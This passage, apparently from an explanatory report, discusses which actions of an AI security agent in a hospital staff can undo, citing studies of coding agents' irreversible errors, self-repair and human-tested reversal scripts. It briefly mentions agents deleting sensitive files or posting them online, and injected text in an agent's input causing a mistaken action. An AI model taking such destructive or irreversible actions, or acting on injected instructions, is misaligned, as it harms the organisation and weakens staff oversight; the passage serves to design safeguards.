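Defender's list of actions that staff can undo includes isolating a machine, quarantining a file, stopping a service and removing a scheduled task. It does not include deleting a file or killing a process. Staff also cannot take back a message the agent sent outside the hospital.

Xiao and colleagues found this problem to be common among coding agents' mistakes. In 18 of the 25 categories they tested, including deleting sensitive files or posting them online, they judged the damage irreversible and measured only whether their software could prevent a repeat. When they had a model write the recovery rules, some of the rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

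Their software has the agent repair its own mistake. This usually worked in the other categories, but an agent that misidentified laptop 385 could do so again during the repair, and any injected text that caused the error might still be in its input. Vallabhaneni and colleagues similarly require the agent to write a script that reverses each action it proposes. Staff should test that script before approving the action, or use release steps a person wrote in advance.

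Even isolation is only partly reversible. Zeltser's matrix lists it among the changes an AI can undo, but Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify disconnecting a machine as irreversible and require approval for it. Releasing laptop 385 restores its connection at once, but if the payroll deadline passed while it was isolated, the hospital's staff will still be paid late.
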